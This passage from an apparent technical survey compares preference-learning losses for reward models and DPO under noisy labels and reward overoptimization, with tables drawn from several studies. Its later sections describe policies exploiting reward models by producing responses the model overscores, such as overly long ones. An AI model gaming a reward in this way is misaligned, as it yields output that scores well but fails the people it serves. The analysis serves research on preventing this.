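(1 - ε)(d - m)^2 + ε(d + m)^2 = (d - (1 - 2ε)m)^2 + constant.

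Flipping a fraction ε of the labels only lowers the average target from m to (1 - 2ε)m. A scalar head can match this by multiplying all its scores by 1 - 2ε, so the scores that minimize the loss stay in the same order.

Nishimori and colleagues apply the symmetric-loss proof to preference pairs and extend it to flip rates that depend on which response the dataset lists first. They argue that such flips are equivalent to uniform ones at the average rate, because swapping the two responses along with their label leaves the loss unchanged. This is true if the listing order is random, but not for one of their examples, an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Suppose this annotator never errs when GPT-4's response is better, but errs 40% of the time when GPT-3.5's is. The factor 1 - 2ε, where ε is the error rate, is 1 for pairs where GPT-4's response is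 better and 0.2 for pairs where GPT-3.5's is. The second group therefore counts for a fifth as much as the first, so a different reward model may minimise the loss.

### Pairs of handwritten digits

To test the theory on reward models, Nishimori and colleagues built pairs of images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They used each image's digit as its true reward and generated the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. They then reversed some of the labels in a training set of 10,000 pairs, trained a small convolutional network for 100 epochs, and measured how often it scored the larger digit higher in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, averaged over five seeds. The last column was calculated separately from their results and gives the share of training labels that favour the larger digit, assuming all ten digits are equally common.

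| Labels reversed | Log-sigmoid | Hinge | Linear | Sigmoid | Ramp | Correct training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| 10% flips | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 83.1 |
| 20% flips | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 | 86.8 | 74.9 |
| 30% flips | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 66.6 |
| 40% flips | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 58.3 |

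When the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, scores fell by about 32 points with the log-sigmoid and hinge losses, and by 21 or 22 points with the sigmoid and ramp losses. Standard deviations between seeds were mostly below 2 points, so this difference is far too large to be chance.

The "no flips" row still contains errors, because the Bradley-Terry formula makes a 4 lose to a 3 in 27% of comparisons. At every flip rate, the log-sigmoid and hinge models were about as accurate as the labels they trained on. This would be expected if the networks memorized their labels, including the errors, and 100 epochs on 10,000 pairs was ample training for that.

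The sigmoid and ramp losses make it harder for a network to memorize wrong labels. A network tends to learn the general pattern first, which gives the mislabelled pairs large negative gaps. These losses have almost no slope there, so the network doesn't learn the wrong labels in the remaining epochs. The linear loss is also symmetric, but it keeps training the network on those pairs, so the theorem alone can't explain the results for the sigmoid and ramp losses.

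Even with no labels flipped, the linear loss reaches an accuracy of only 77.7%. Nishimori and colleagues limited every score to between -20 and 20. Under the linear loss, each digit's score contributes in proportion to its net wins, so the best score is 20 for any digit that wins more than it loses and -20 for any other digit. The digits from 5 to 9 therefore all score 20, and the digits from 0 to 4 all score -20. Of the 45 possible pairings of different digits, 25 have one digit from each group, and the other 20 are ties. Guessing the ties gives an accuracy of 35/45, or 77.8%, almost exactly the measured figure. Random flips make the net wins smaller but don't change their signs, so in theory they don't affect the linear loss's ranking at all, though that ranking only separates the digits into two groups.

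Its accuracy still fell to 61.6%, because the theorem applies to the expected loss over unlimited data. When 40% of labels are flipped, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by only 20 percentage points. The signal is a fifth as strong as with clean labels, so averaging out the noise to the same relative precision takes about 25 times as many pairs. In a small dataset, many images appear in only one pair, so each one's whole win-loss record depends on a single label.

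### Smaller drops in language models

Nishimori and colleagues then trained policies directly on preferences. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned it on preferred responses, and trained it for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from either Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the policy's responses were more helpful than reference responses. These are the win rates in per cent:

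| Dataset and loss | No flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH, log-sigmoid (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| Anthropic HH, sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Anthropic HH, ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 79.7 |
| UltraFeedback, log-sigmoid (DPO) | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |
| UltraFeedback, ramp | 61.2 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 59.5 |

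Plain DPO dropped only about 5 points on either dataset. The sigmoid loss always scored higher than DPO, by 1.3 to 2.6 points on Anthropic HH and by 3.0 to 5.8 on UltraFeedback. The ramp loss was less dependable, and on Anthropic HH its score fell slightly more than DPO's between no flips and 40%. The ten seeds used for each figure changed only the sampled responses, so the comparison probably understates how much the results would vary between training runs.

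The number of epochs is the most obvious reason wrong labels hurt DPO so much less than the log-sigmoid model of digits. In one epoch, a model trains on each wrong label once and has little chance to memorize it. The policies also started from a language model that could already write helpful responses, whereas the digit model had to learn everything from the noisy pairs. Win rate also differs from ranking accuracy, because a policy that learned nothing from the preferences would keep the starting model's win rate rather than fall to 50%.

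The size of the gaps may also matter. With a β of 0.1, one epoch probably leaves most gaps small, where the log-sigmoid loss is close to a straight line and therefore nearly symmetric. Van Rooyen and colleagues similarly conclude that, in linear models, a strong enough penalty on the weights makes most standard losses resistant to flipped labels.

Liang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that extra epochs can do harm when labels are flipped. They trained policies with DPO on TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. With 20% of the labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. Without added flips, Llama's win rate rose from 49.0% after one epoch to 53.6% after two.

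### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

Instead of choosing a symmetric loss, a developer who has an estimate of the flip rate can build it into the log-sigmoid loss. There are two common ways to do this, and they change the pair weight in opposite directions. Label smoothing averages the loss over both possible labels, using the identity loss(-d) = loss(d) + d:

smoothed loss = (1 - ε) × loss(d) + ε × loss(-d) = loss(d) + εd,

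w(d) = sigmoid(-d) - ε.

The weight reaches zero when the gap between the scores is log((1 - ε)/ε), which is 2.2 for an ε of 10% and 1.4 for 20%. At larger gaps, the loss pushes the scores closer together.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

unbiased loss = [(1 - ε) × loss(d) - ε × loss(-d)] / (1 - 2ε) = loss(d) - εd / (1 - 2ε),

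w(d) = sigmoid(-d) + ε / (1 - 2ε).

To see why they call it unbiased, average it over the flips. A correct label occurs with probability 1 - ε and a reversed one with probability ε, so loss(d) ends up multiplied by ((1 - ε)^2 - ε^2) / (1 - 2ε), which is 1, and the terms in loss(-d) cancel. On average, training minimizes the ordinary log-sigmoid loss on the true labels. Here are the weights of both corrections at the five gaps used earlier:

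| Loss | Gap -4 | Gap -0.5 | Gap 0.5 | Gap 2 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 20% | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.18 | -0.08 | -0.19 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 40% | 0.58 | 0.22 | -0.02 | -0.28 | -0.39 |
| Unbiased, ε = 20% | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Unbiased, ε = 40% | 2.98 | 2.62 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 2.01 |

Unlike the sigmoid loss, neither correction reduces the influence of a suspicious pair relative to the others. Label smoothing still gives a pair with a gap of -4 by far the largest weight, though it does prevent scores from growing endlessly on memorized labels. It also doesn't undo the flips, because in expectation it has the same effect as reversing a further fraction ε of the labels at random. If one response in each pair is clearly better and 20% of labels are wrong, the gap settles at 1.4 under the log-sigmoid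 loss, and label smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it to 0.75.

The unbiased correction undoes the effect of flipped labels, but the weight it gives each comparison never falls below ε/(1 - 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. It equals the log-sigmoid loss plus a multiple of the linear loss, and the linear part dominates at a flip rate of 40%. Correctly ranked pairs therefore keep pushing the rewards apart however large the gap, and because they outnumber the wrongly labelled pairs, they can cancel their effect. On a finite dataset, the loss has no lower bound, so a network that can fit every label will keep widening the gaps throughout training.

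A wrong estimate of ε can also make the loss remove real disagreement as though it were error. With ε set to 20%, any pair on which at least 80% of votes agree has no finite best gap, even if no votes were flipped and the minority votes come from people with different tastes.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the corrections with 40% of the labels flipped, on a task in which GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. One test is especially useful here because they trained a separate reward model and then a policy with PPO. The table gives the mean true reward of the policies' reviews after 1,000 steps of preference training, which was followed by PPO for the results in the last column.

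| Training | Direct (DPO) | Separate reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Log-sigmoid, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased correction, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased correction performed best in both designs. Label smoothing hurt the policy in direct training but helped when there was a separate reward model, so DPO results about noise may not apply to reward models. Chowdhury and colleagues don't discuss this difference and describe the two sets of results as similar. In direct training, they also tried a hinge loss, which scored 0.90, and a squared loss, which scored 0.82.

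The unbiased correction had an advantage here because the flips were uniform and the researchers had set the rate themselves. On Anthropic HH, where they had to guess the rate, an ε of 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate improved on the starting policy by 51% with the unbiased correction, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with label smoothing. An ε of 10% is well below the 25% noise that Im and Li cite for this dataset, possibly because the log-sigmoid loss already allows for ordinary disagreement and only errors beyond it need correcting.

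Later comparisons give conflicting results for the unbiased correction. Nishimori and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and gave both label smoothing and the unbiased correction the true flip rate, yet both came within 0.1 points of plain DPO on Anthropic HH and slightly below it on UltraFeedback. However, the formulas in their appendix contain errors. The label-smoothing loss as printed would favour the rejected response, and the win rates are too good for the code to have used it. The printed "unbiased" loss is label smoothing multiplied by a constant, so if the code used that formula, the experiment never tested the unbiased correction. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, the unbiased correction beat plain DPO at 40% flips with both base models on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 10.8 points, but without added flips it scored below DPO every time, by up to 3.6 points. At 40% flips,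 label smoothing beat DPO on every dataset with Llama-2-7B but fell behind it with Mistral-7B, scoring 58.9% against 82.7% on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, with no added flips, label smoothing scored below the plain loss in one study and above it in another.

### Mixing the log-sigmoid and sigmoid losses

The method that Liang and colleagues propose, Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), combines a new loss with a filter for bad labels. The loss is a weighted sum:

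ROPO loss = 4α/(1 + α)^2 × [log-sigmoid loss + α × sigmoid loss].

With the α of 14 that Liang and colleagues usually use, the pair weight peaks near 1 at a gap just below zero. It is 0.31 at a gap of -4 and 0.02 at a gap of 5. As the gap becomes more negative, the weight levels off at about a quarter of its peak instead of vanishing, so training can still correct a badly misranked pair. Liang and colleagues keep some of the log-sigmoid loss partly because it makes the model favor the majority's choice less strongly than the sigmoid loss would. They hope this will protect minority views.

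During training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, generates new responses to the prompts from those pairs, and labels an original response as better than a new one. With the full method, Mistral-7B's win rate on TL;DR fell only from 79.0% with no labels flipped to 75.8% with 40% flipped. With DPO, it fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. Liang and colleagues take ROPO's 16-point lead with no labels flipped as evidence that the original labels are noisy, but the lead could just as well come from the extra responses.

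Their ablation separates the parts. These are Mistral-7B's win rates after training on UltraFeedback:

| Method | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss added 3.7 points and filtering another 1.7, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part. Without flips, the loss alone scored 1.4 points below DPO, but that DPO figure is the published score of another team's model, so neither this gap nor the size of DPO's decline is reliable. Nishimori and colleagues also tested the ROPO loss without the filter or the new responses. With 40% flipped, it reached 81.2% on Anthropic HH and 58.4% on UltraFeedback, between DPO and the pure sigmoid loss on both.

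The filter depends on mislabelled pairs having the highest losses. After ROPO training, 60% of the TL;DR pairs in the highest-loss fifth had flipped labels, compared with about 34% after DPO training. This difference must come from the gaps that each kind of training produced, because the log-sigmoid and sigmoid losses both fall as the gap grows and would rank one model's pairs in the same order. Even with ROPO, 40% of the pairs marked for removal had their original labels.

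### Guarantees for short training runs

Im and Li ask a different question, which is how much noise the standard losses can tolerate if training stops early. Their theorem covers the log-sigmoid, hinge and squared losses in direct preference training. It assumes that the model's final vectors form two clusters on a sphere, one for prompts where a certain answer is right and one for prompts where the opposite answer is right. Let N be the number of examples, H the length of the vectors and γ a measure of how tightly each cluster is concentrated. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions and the flip rate is below

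1/2 - constant × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N),

then with high probability the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most

c × e^(-Hγ^2 / (5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. The flip rate doesn't appear in the second formula. Below the threshold, noise leaves the bound on the error unchanged, and more data moves the threshold closer to one half. For loosely concentrated clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ^2(1 - 2ε)^2), apart from logarithmic factors. Raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% multiplies that requirement by nine.

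Pair weights can explain this result. Early in training, the standard losses behave like the linear loss and weight all pairs about equally, so the mislabelled pairs cancel against correctly labelled ones in the average. After long training, the correctly labelled pairs saturate and lose their weight but the mislabelled ones don't, so they no longer cancel.

Im and Li checked the theory on statements about AI behaviour, training Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs. The average vectors of the positive and negative statements were 18.3 apart for one behaviour, a willingness to make acausal trades, and 5.1 apart for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Under all three losses, accuracy began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate on the second behaviour than on the first. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements further and stayed accurate with more noise, while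 a smaller model separated them less and lost accuracy with less noise. How well a model represents a distinction may therefore matter more than which of these losses it trains with. However, the task is much easier than judging long responses, since each statement has one of two opposite answers.

### When the misranked pair is right

The sigmoid and ramp losses limit the effect of mislabelled pairs by ignoring badly misranked ones, but a pair can also be badly misranked because the model is wrong. Suppose most preferred responses in a dataset are long, but for a few medical questions the right response is a short warning. A model that has learned to reward length might give these pairs a gap of -4. The sigmoid loss then gives each of them a weight of 0.018, the same weight it gives a pair with a reversed label and the same gap. Any loss that depends only on the gap will treat the two kinds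 of pair alike. The tempered-log loss, which also gives little weight to badly misranked pairs, lost four points on RewardBench's tempting wrong answers, perhaps for this reason.

Giving misranked pairs more weight lets the effects of similar pairs combine. The medical pairs all train the model to recognize the same kind of prompt, so their effects add up, while random flips among similar prompts push the model in both directions and largely cancel. A loss that removes a pair's influence as soon as the model disagrees with its label prevents this. Filtering goes further and removes the pair itself. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which a filter might discard because of one wrong label. They therefore generate new responses to discarded prompts.

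If a reward model's mistakes are independent of the labelling errors, most of the pairs it appears to misrank are mislabelled when the share of flipped labels is higher than the model's error rate. Suppose the model picks the truly better response 90% of the time. If 20% of labels are flipped, 18% of all pairs look misranked because the label is wrong and 8% because the model is, so about 69% of the apparent mistakes are bad labels. If 5% are flipped, the figures are 4.5% and 9.5%, and only about 32% of the apparent mistakes are bad labels. Early in training, or on difficult subjects, most apparent mistakes are more likely to be the model's own.

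Nishimori and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators are more likely to confuse similar responses than distinct ones, but their theory doesn't cover error rates that vary in this way. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) draws on psychological research in which people decide slowly when two options are nearly equal in value. In its decision model, a person gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the person chooses wrongly 2% of the time when the rewards differ by 2, and 12% of the time when they differ by 1. When the rewards are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option.

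These choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from a change of scale. If all errors arose this way, the log-sigmoid loss would need no correction, because its error model matches this pattern and it would recover the right order and relative gaps from unlimited data. Uniform flips are harder for it to handle. A 20% flip rate caps the probability of every recorded preference at 80%, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the resulting probabilities exactly.

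A symmetric loss also handles errors on close pairs fairly well. If pair i has its own flip rate ε_i, the proof applies to each pair separately, and the expected noisy loss is the average of (1 - 2ε_i) × loss(d_i) plus a constant. A near-tie with 45% errors then gets a tenth of the weight of a pair that annotators never get wrong, which seems reasonable. But if annotators get some kind of pair wrong more than half the time, for instance because a confident false answer reads better than a hesitant true one, the factor is negative and the reward model is trained towards the wrong order. The log-sigmoid loss has the same problem, since it fits whichever order most labels favour.

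Extra information about each label could separate errors from hard cases better than any change to the loss. Sawarni and colleagues propose recording how long annotators take to make each choice, which adds little work. When the model misranks a pair, a slow choice suggests a near-tie, while a quick one suggests either a clear difference that the model has missed or a careless click. The times are harder to interpret for long responses because they include reading, and the experiments used synthetic data and images. A simpler check is to have several careful annotators relabel a random sample of badly misranked pairs from each subject. If most of the original labels turn out to be wrong for chat prompts but right for code, a single loss for the whole dataset would suit only one of the two subjects.

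## Overoptimization and reward hacking

A policy exploits a reward model by producing responses that the model scores too highly. The training loss could make this easier if it leads the model to give extreme scores to responses that annotators have rarely compared, or leaves it reliant on simple cues such as length. Small examples and related models give some evidence for both problems. But the direct comparisons of overoptimization under different loss curves all used policies trained without a separate reward model.

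### When one vote decides a score

In the earlier example from Zhu and colleagues, three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. If that single vote goes to the third response, training with the log-sigmoid loss keeps raising the third score, because no vote favors the first response over the third. The first two scores settle about 1 point apart. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the learned reward always writes the third response and earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

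They also prove that more data doesn't rule this out. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fully trained model has at least a 9% chance of an arbitrarily large loss on new data. In their construction, each of the n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving the third response. There is at least a 36% chance that exactly one does, and when that happens, there is more than a 26% chance that the worse response wins that comparison.

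The single vote has a different effect under other losses. With a margin of 1, the hinge loss stops widening the gap once the third response scores 1 point above the first. The squared loss with a target of 1 also stops there, but it puts the first two responses only 0.46 points apart. The linear loss with a penalty on the squared scores gives each response a score proportional to its net wins, which are about 461, -462 and 1, so the first response still ranks first.

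Suppose the reference model writes the first two responses 49.5% of the time each and the third 1% of the time, and that log-sigmoid training stops when the third response scores 3 points above the first. The table shows the percentage of the time that the best KL-penalized policy writes the first response. Only that response has any true reward, so the percentage also measures true quality. The linear scores are scaled so that the first two responses are 1 point apart.

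| Loss | KL penalty 2 | KL penalty 1 | KL penalty 0.5 | KL penalty 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sigmoid | 59 | 56 | 11 | almost 0 |
| Squared | 55 | 59 | 65 | 44 |
| Hinge | 61 | 70 | 78 | 47 |
| Linear, with a penalty on the scores | 62 | 72 | 88 | 98 |

Under the first three losses, quality rises and then falls as the KL penalty weakens, which is a small example of overoptimization. The best penalty gives about 60% with the log-sigmoid loss and 78% with the hinge loss. Tuning the penalty can't remove this difference, because the size of the unreliable gap relative to the reliable one depends on the loss. The hinge loss has no such advantage in best-of-N sampling, since all three losses rank the third response first.

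The example makes the linear loss look better than it is, because the response with the most comparisons is also the best one. With this loss, a response that won all of its 10 comparisons would score far below one that won 600 out of 1,000. The example also overstates the danger of the log-sigmoid loss. A real reward model predicts scores from text, so one vote rarely determines a score by itself, and in a single epoch the model trains on that vote only once.

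### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, gives every vote a label q that starts at 1. After each pass through the data, the algorithm moves the label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new q = (1 - b) × old q + b × sigmoid(d),

where b is a rate between 0 and 1. The pair weight is then q - sigmoid(d), as with Apple's soft labels, so it can reach zero at a finite gap. If the gap stays the same, each update multiplies the weight by 1 - b.

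The method relies on common comparisons moving the scores faster than rare ones do. The score gap for a common comparison reaches the right size before the labels have changed much, while the labels for a rare comparison soften before its gap has grown. Zhu and colleagues prove that the predicted probability for a pair with many votes gets close to the actual share of votes, provided the labels hardly change during the run.

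They also conclude that the algorithm would eventually return every gap to zero, so training has to stop before then. But their equations use one shared label for the votes on both sides of a pair, while the algorithm as printed gives each vote its own label. With separate labels, training stops wherever the labels match the predictions, even if the gap is not zero.

For a single pair, a short calculation gives the final gap. Let q now be the average label in favour of one response, which starts at s, the share of votes for that response. With very small steps, the gap changes at a rate of A × (q - sigmoid(d)), where A is proportional to the learning rate and the number of votes. The label changes at a rate of -b × (q - sigmoid(d)). The gap therefore always moves A/b times as far as the label, in the opposite direction, and starting from a gap of zero they come to rest at

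d = (A/b) × (s - sigmoid(d)).

The log-sigmoid loss with an added penalty proportional to d^2 has its minimum at the same gap. If A/b is 1 for a single vote, that vote produces a gap of 0.40 instead of an infinite one. A thousand votes split 73 to 27 produce a gap of 0.995, close to the true value of 1.

Smoothing limits the damage from a misleading vote but doesn't always restore the right order. In the example, solving for all three scores at this setting puts the first response 0.10 points above the third. If the labels move half as fast, the third response is 0.18 points above the first.

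Zhu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. As the KL penalty weakened, true reward fell with the plain loss but reached the best possible value with smoothing. They show results for only one random seed because the outcome depends heavily on which comparisons the simulation draws.

The paper's larger test used PPO to train a policy with 125 million parameters on Anthropic HH prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and supplied the true reward. For both methods, the test used the learned reward model with the lowest validation loss. With the plain loss, true reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, but with smoothing it kept rising. On a second dataset of summary comparisons, the two kinds of reward model differed little in loss or accuracy, yet the policies differed significantly in true reward.

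Smoothing may not have worked for the reason the theory gives. With b set to 0.7, as in these experiments, a pair's weight falls to 30% after one update and 9% after two, if its gap doesn't change. All the later epochs together then carry less than half the weight of the first, so the method works much like early stopping. The theorem, by contrast, assumes that the labels hardly change. Zhu and colleagues also reloaded the best checkpoint after each epoch, which by itself limits how far the validation loss can rise.

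The size of the scores may also explain some of the benefit. Smoothing tends to shrink the gaps between them, so the same KL coefficient restrains the policy more. The coefficient was only 0.001, and Zhu and colleagues don't report tuning it separately for each reward model. The plain loss with a stronger KL penalty might therefore have achieved some of the same benefit.

### Gradient starvation and length

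Saturation could also stop a reward model from learning about quality once it has learned a simpler cue. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops the theory and illustrates it with a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network trained on the book can learn to predict the best moves by following the arrows, which leaves it almost no errors from which to learn chess.

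In preference data, length could have the same effect as the arrows. Suppose the preferred response in every pair is one unit better in quality and three units longer, and a linear head has one coefficient for quality and one for length. If the lengths were equal, a constant weight of 1 would widen the gap by one point per unit of training time, and 50 units under the log-sigmoid loss would raise the quality coefficient to 3.9. With the length difference, the same training raises it to only 0.6, because length also widens the gap and the pairs saturate sooner.

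The log-sigmoid loss doesn't by itself make the reward model favour length more than the linear loss does, since the length coefficient is three times the quality coefficient under both. The balance changes if the network takes time to learn a useful representation of quality. If it learns only from length for the first 50 units of time, the pair weight under the log-sigmoid loss has fallen to 0.002 by the time the quality feature appears. Under the linear loss the weight would still be 1, so the quality coefficient could still catch up.

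But saturation can also correct a length bias. Suppose the better response is three units longer in 80% of pairs and three units shorter in the other 20%. Under the linear loss, the length coefficient stays at 1.8 times the quality coefficient, and the model misranks every pair in which the shorter response is better. Under the log-sigmoid loss, those pairs keep their weight while the others saturate. The length coefficient levels off near 0.23 and the quality coefficient keeps growing, so the model eventually ranks every pair correctly. This agrees with the maximum-margin theorem, because the maximum-margin direction here depends only on quality. Gradient starvation is therefore a danger mainly when the data contain few pairs in which a cue such as length fails.

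One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained model's response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens in a two-feature problem when the features have unequal strengths and the training examples mix them slightly. The proof applies to a wide network that behaves like a linear model and is trained with the log-sigmoid loss and weight decay.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs. For a preference pair, this would give

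loss(d) = log(1 + e^(-d)) + (λ/2) × d^2,

w(d) = sigmoid(-d) - λd.

With λ = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a gap of 1.6 and is negative beyond it. The penalty stops an easy feature from widening the gap indefinitely, so a feature that is learned more slowly has more chance to contribute.

The spectral decoupling penalty worked well on images. In one test, the network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with the plain loss and 68.4% with the penalty, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with the penalty still learned the colour cue, but it also relied on shape. In a test on celebrity photographs, blond men made up less than 1% of the training data. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40.4%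 to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The digit experiment used settings tuned on the test distribution. A reward-model developer usually couldn't do this, because nobody knows in advance which cues a policy will exploit.

A search in early December 2026 found no test of gradient starvation in reward models, so its link with length hacking remains a hypothesis.

Some recent methods target shortcuts in reward models, but they don't isolate the effect of saturation. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) measures features such as length, vocabulary variety and sycophancy, and uses them in the training loss. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response without changing its meaning and checks whether the score gap shifts or the ranking flips. It then lowers the weight of pairs sensitive to the rewriting. If gradient starvation is occurring,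 the lower weights should help most early in training, because later the log-sigmoid loss already gives most of those pairs little weight.

Researchers could test this hypothesis directly by taking pairs with reliable labels, lengthening the preferred responses with harmless padding, and training reward models on the original and padded versions. The results would support the hypothesis if padding made the log-sigmoid model worse at ranking new responses of equal length, and a linear or output-penalized loss reduced that decline.

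### Extreme scores and unfamiliar responses

Hong and colleagues studied how scores grow in full-size reward models. Ignoring the constant b, a score is the length of the head's vector w, times the length of the response's final vector h, times the cosine of the angle between them. They found that the length of w stayed at about 1 throughout training. They explain this by the size of the head's gradient, which is the pair weight times the representation distance. The distances are small early in training and the weights are small later, so the gradient is never large. The score gaps grow mainly because the rest of the network moves the two responses' final vectors apart. In 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models, both the average distance and its spread rose during the single training epoch.

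One study tested how reward models handle unfamiliar data, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. It trained reward models on 51,200 pairs of responses from 17 language models. The test sets combined familiar or new prompts with responses from the same language models or from four others. The study defines over-optimization as accuracy improving on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data. This is closer to ordinary overfitting than to a policy exploiting a reward, although overfitting may lead to such exploitation.

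Their regularizer adds the following penalty for each batch:

penalty = λ × (mean score in the batch)^2.

The penalty's derivative is the same for every response in the batch, because each score contributes equally to the mean. The penalty therefore doesn't push back on each response in proportion to that response's own score, as Hong and colleagues say it does. A pair with scores of 50 and -50 adds nothing to the penalty, and widening the gap symmetrically doesn't change it. The penalty controls the average score, which the log-sigmoid loss doesn't constrain, and can restrain extreme scores only indirectly.

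The penalty still made the lengths of the final vectors vary less, and their range was similar on familiar and unfamiliar data. Models trained with the penalty also generalized better than those trained with any of the alternatives, which included the hinge loss and a version of the log-sigmoid loss that divides each gap by the combined size of the two scores. The hinge loss stops widening gaps once they reach the margin, but it did not match the penalty, which suggests that large gaps are only part of the problem.

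In reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the regularized model wrote responses 40% shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0 and had a 7% higher win rate than the policy trained with the plain model. The plain model had probably rewarded length too much. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's score with the average for other responses to the same prompt, so shifting all the scores by a constant would have made no difference. The penalty must also have changed the differences between scores, even though it doesn't act on them directly. In the NormBT study, however, the same regularizer didn't improve accuracy on RewardBench.

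*SoliReward* (2025) trains reward models for generated video. It found that a model trained on ties as well as preferences was about as accurate as a plain Bradley-Terry model but gave better results when used to train the video generator. The paper attributes this to the plain loss creating sharp differences between the scores of good videos, which let the generator gain reward from features unrelated to quality, with little visual improvement. Training on ties keeps the scores of similarly good videos close. But ties also give the reward model extra information, so the result doesn't show that changing the loss curve alone would help.

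### How the loss sets the pull towards the reference model

For policies trained directly on preferences, Tang and colleagues use the expansion around zero to predict how strongly each loss holds the policy near its reference model. Let ρ be the policy's log-probability ratio for the preferred response minus its ratio for the rejected one, both relative to the reference model, so the score gap is βρ. For a smooth loss f and a small gap,

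f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) × βρ + (1/2) × f''(0) × (βρ)^2.

The slope f'(0) is negative, so the middle term widens the gap. If the curvature f''(0) is positive, the last term pulls ρ back towards zero, where the policy agrees with the reference model on that pair. The two terms balance when

βρ = |f'(0)| / f''(0).

The ratio f''(0)/|f'(0)| therefore sets the strength of the regularization. It is 1/2 for the log-sigmoid and Savage losses, and 1 for the exponential loss and for the squared and truncated quadratic losses with a target of 1. Near a tie, DPO with a β of 2 should therefore regularize about as strongly as the squared loss with a β of 1. The linear loss has no curvature, so it does not regularize in this way, and the hinge loss does not until the gap reaches the margin.

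The ratio also describes how quickly a pair begins to saturate, because the slope of the weight divided by the weight itself, both at a gap of zero, equals the negative of the ratio. This saturation result also applies to scalar-head reward models, but they have no reference model to return to.

The approximation fails at large gaps, as Tang and colleagues show with three responses that are always ranked in the same order. Policies trained with the log-sigmoid, exponential and Savage losses, whose weights never quite reach zero, chose the top response almost every time, even with a β of 1. The squared, hinge and truncated quadratic losses kept the policy closer to the reference model.

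A loss that limits ρ on the training pairs may still not control KL divergence. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty equals the gradient of the average of ρ^2/2 over pairs written by the current policy, but offline training uses pairs from a fixed dataset. In their summarization experiments, KL divergence and the average of ρ^2/2 over the dataset pairs moved together while the policy was close to the reference model, but not when β was small and the policy had moved further away.

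### Overoptimization under different losses

Tang and colleagues then compared six losses: log-sigmoid, squared, hinge, exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage. They relabelled a summarization dataset with an 11-billion-parameter preference model and trained policies with each loss at many values of β, saving checkpoints over 20,000 steps. They used the same preference model to compare the policies' summaries with those of a strong fixed policy.

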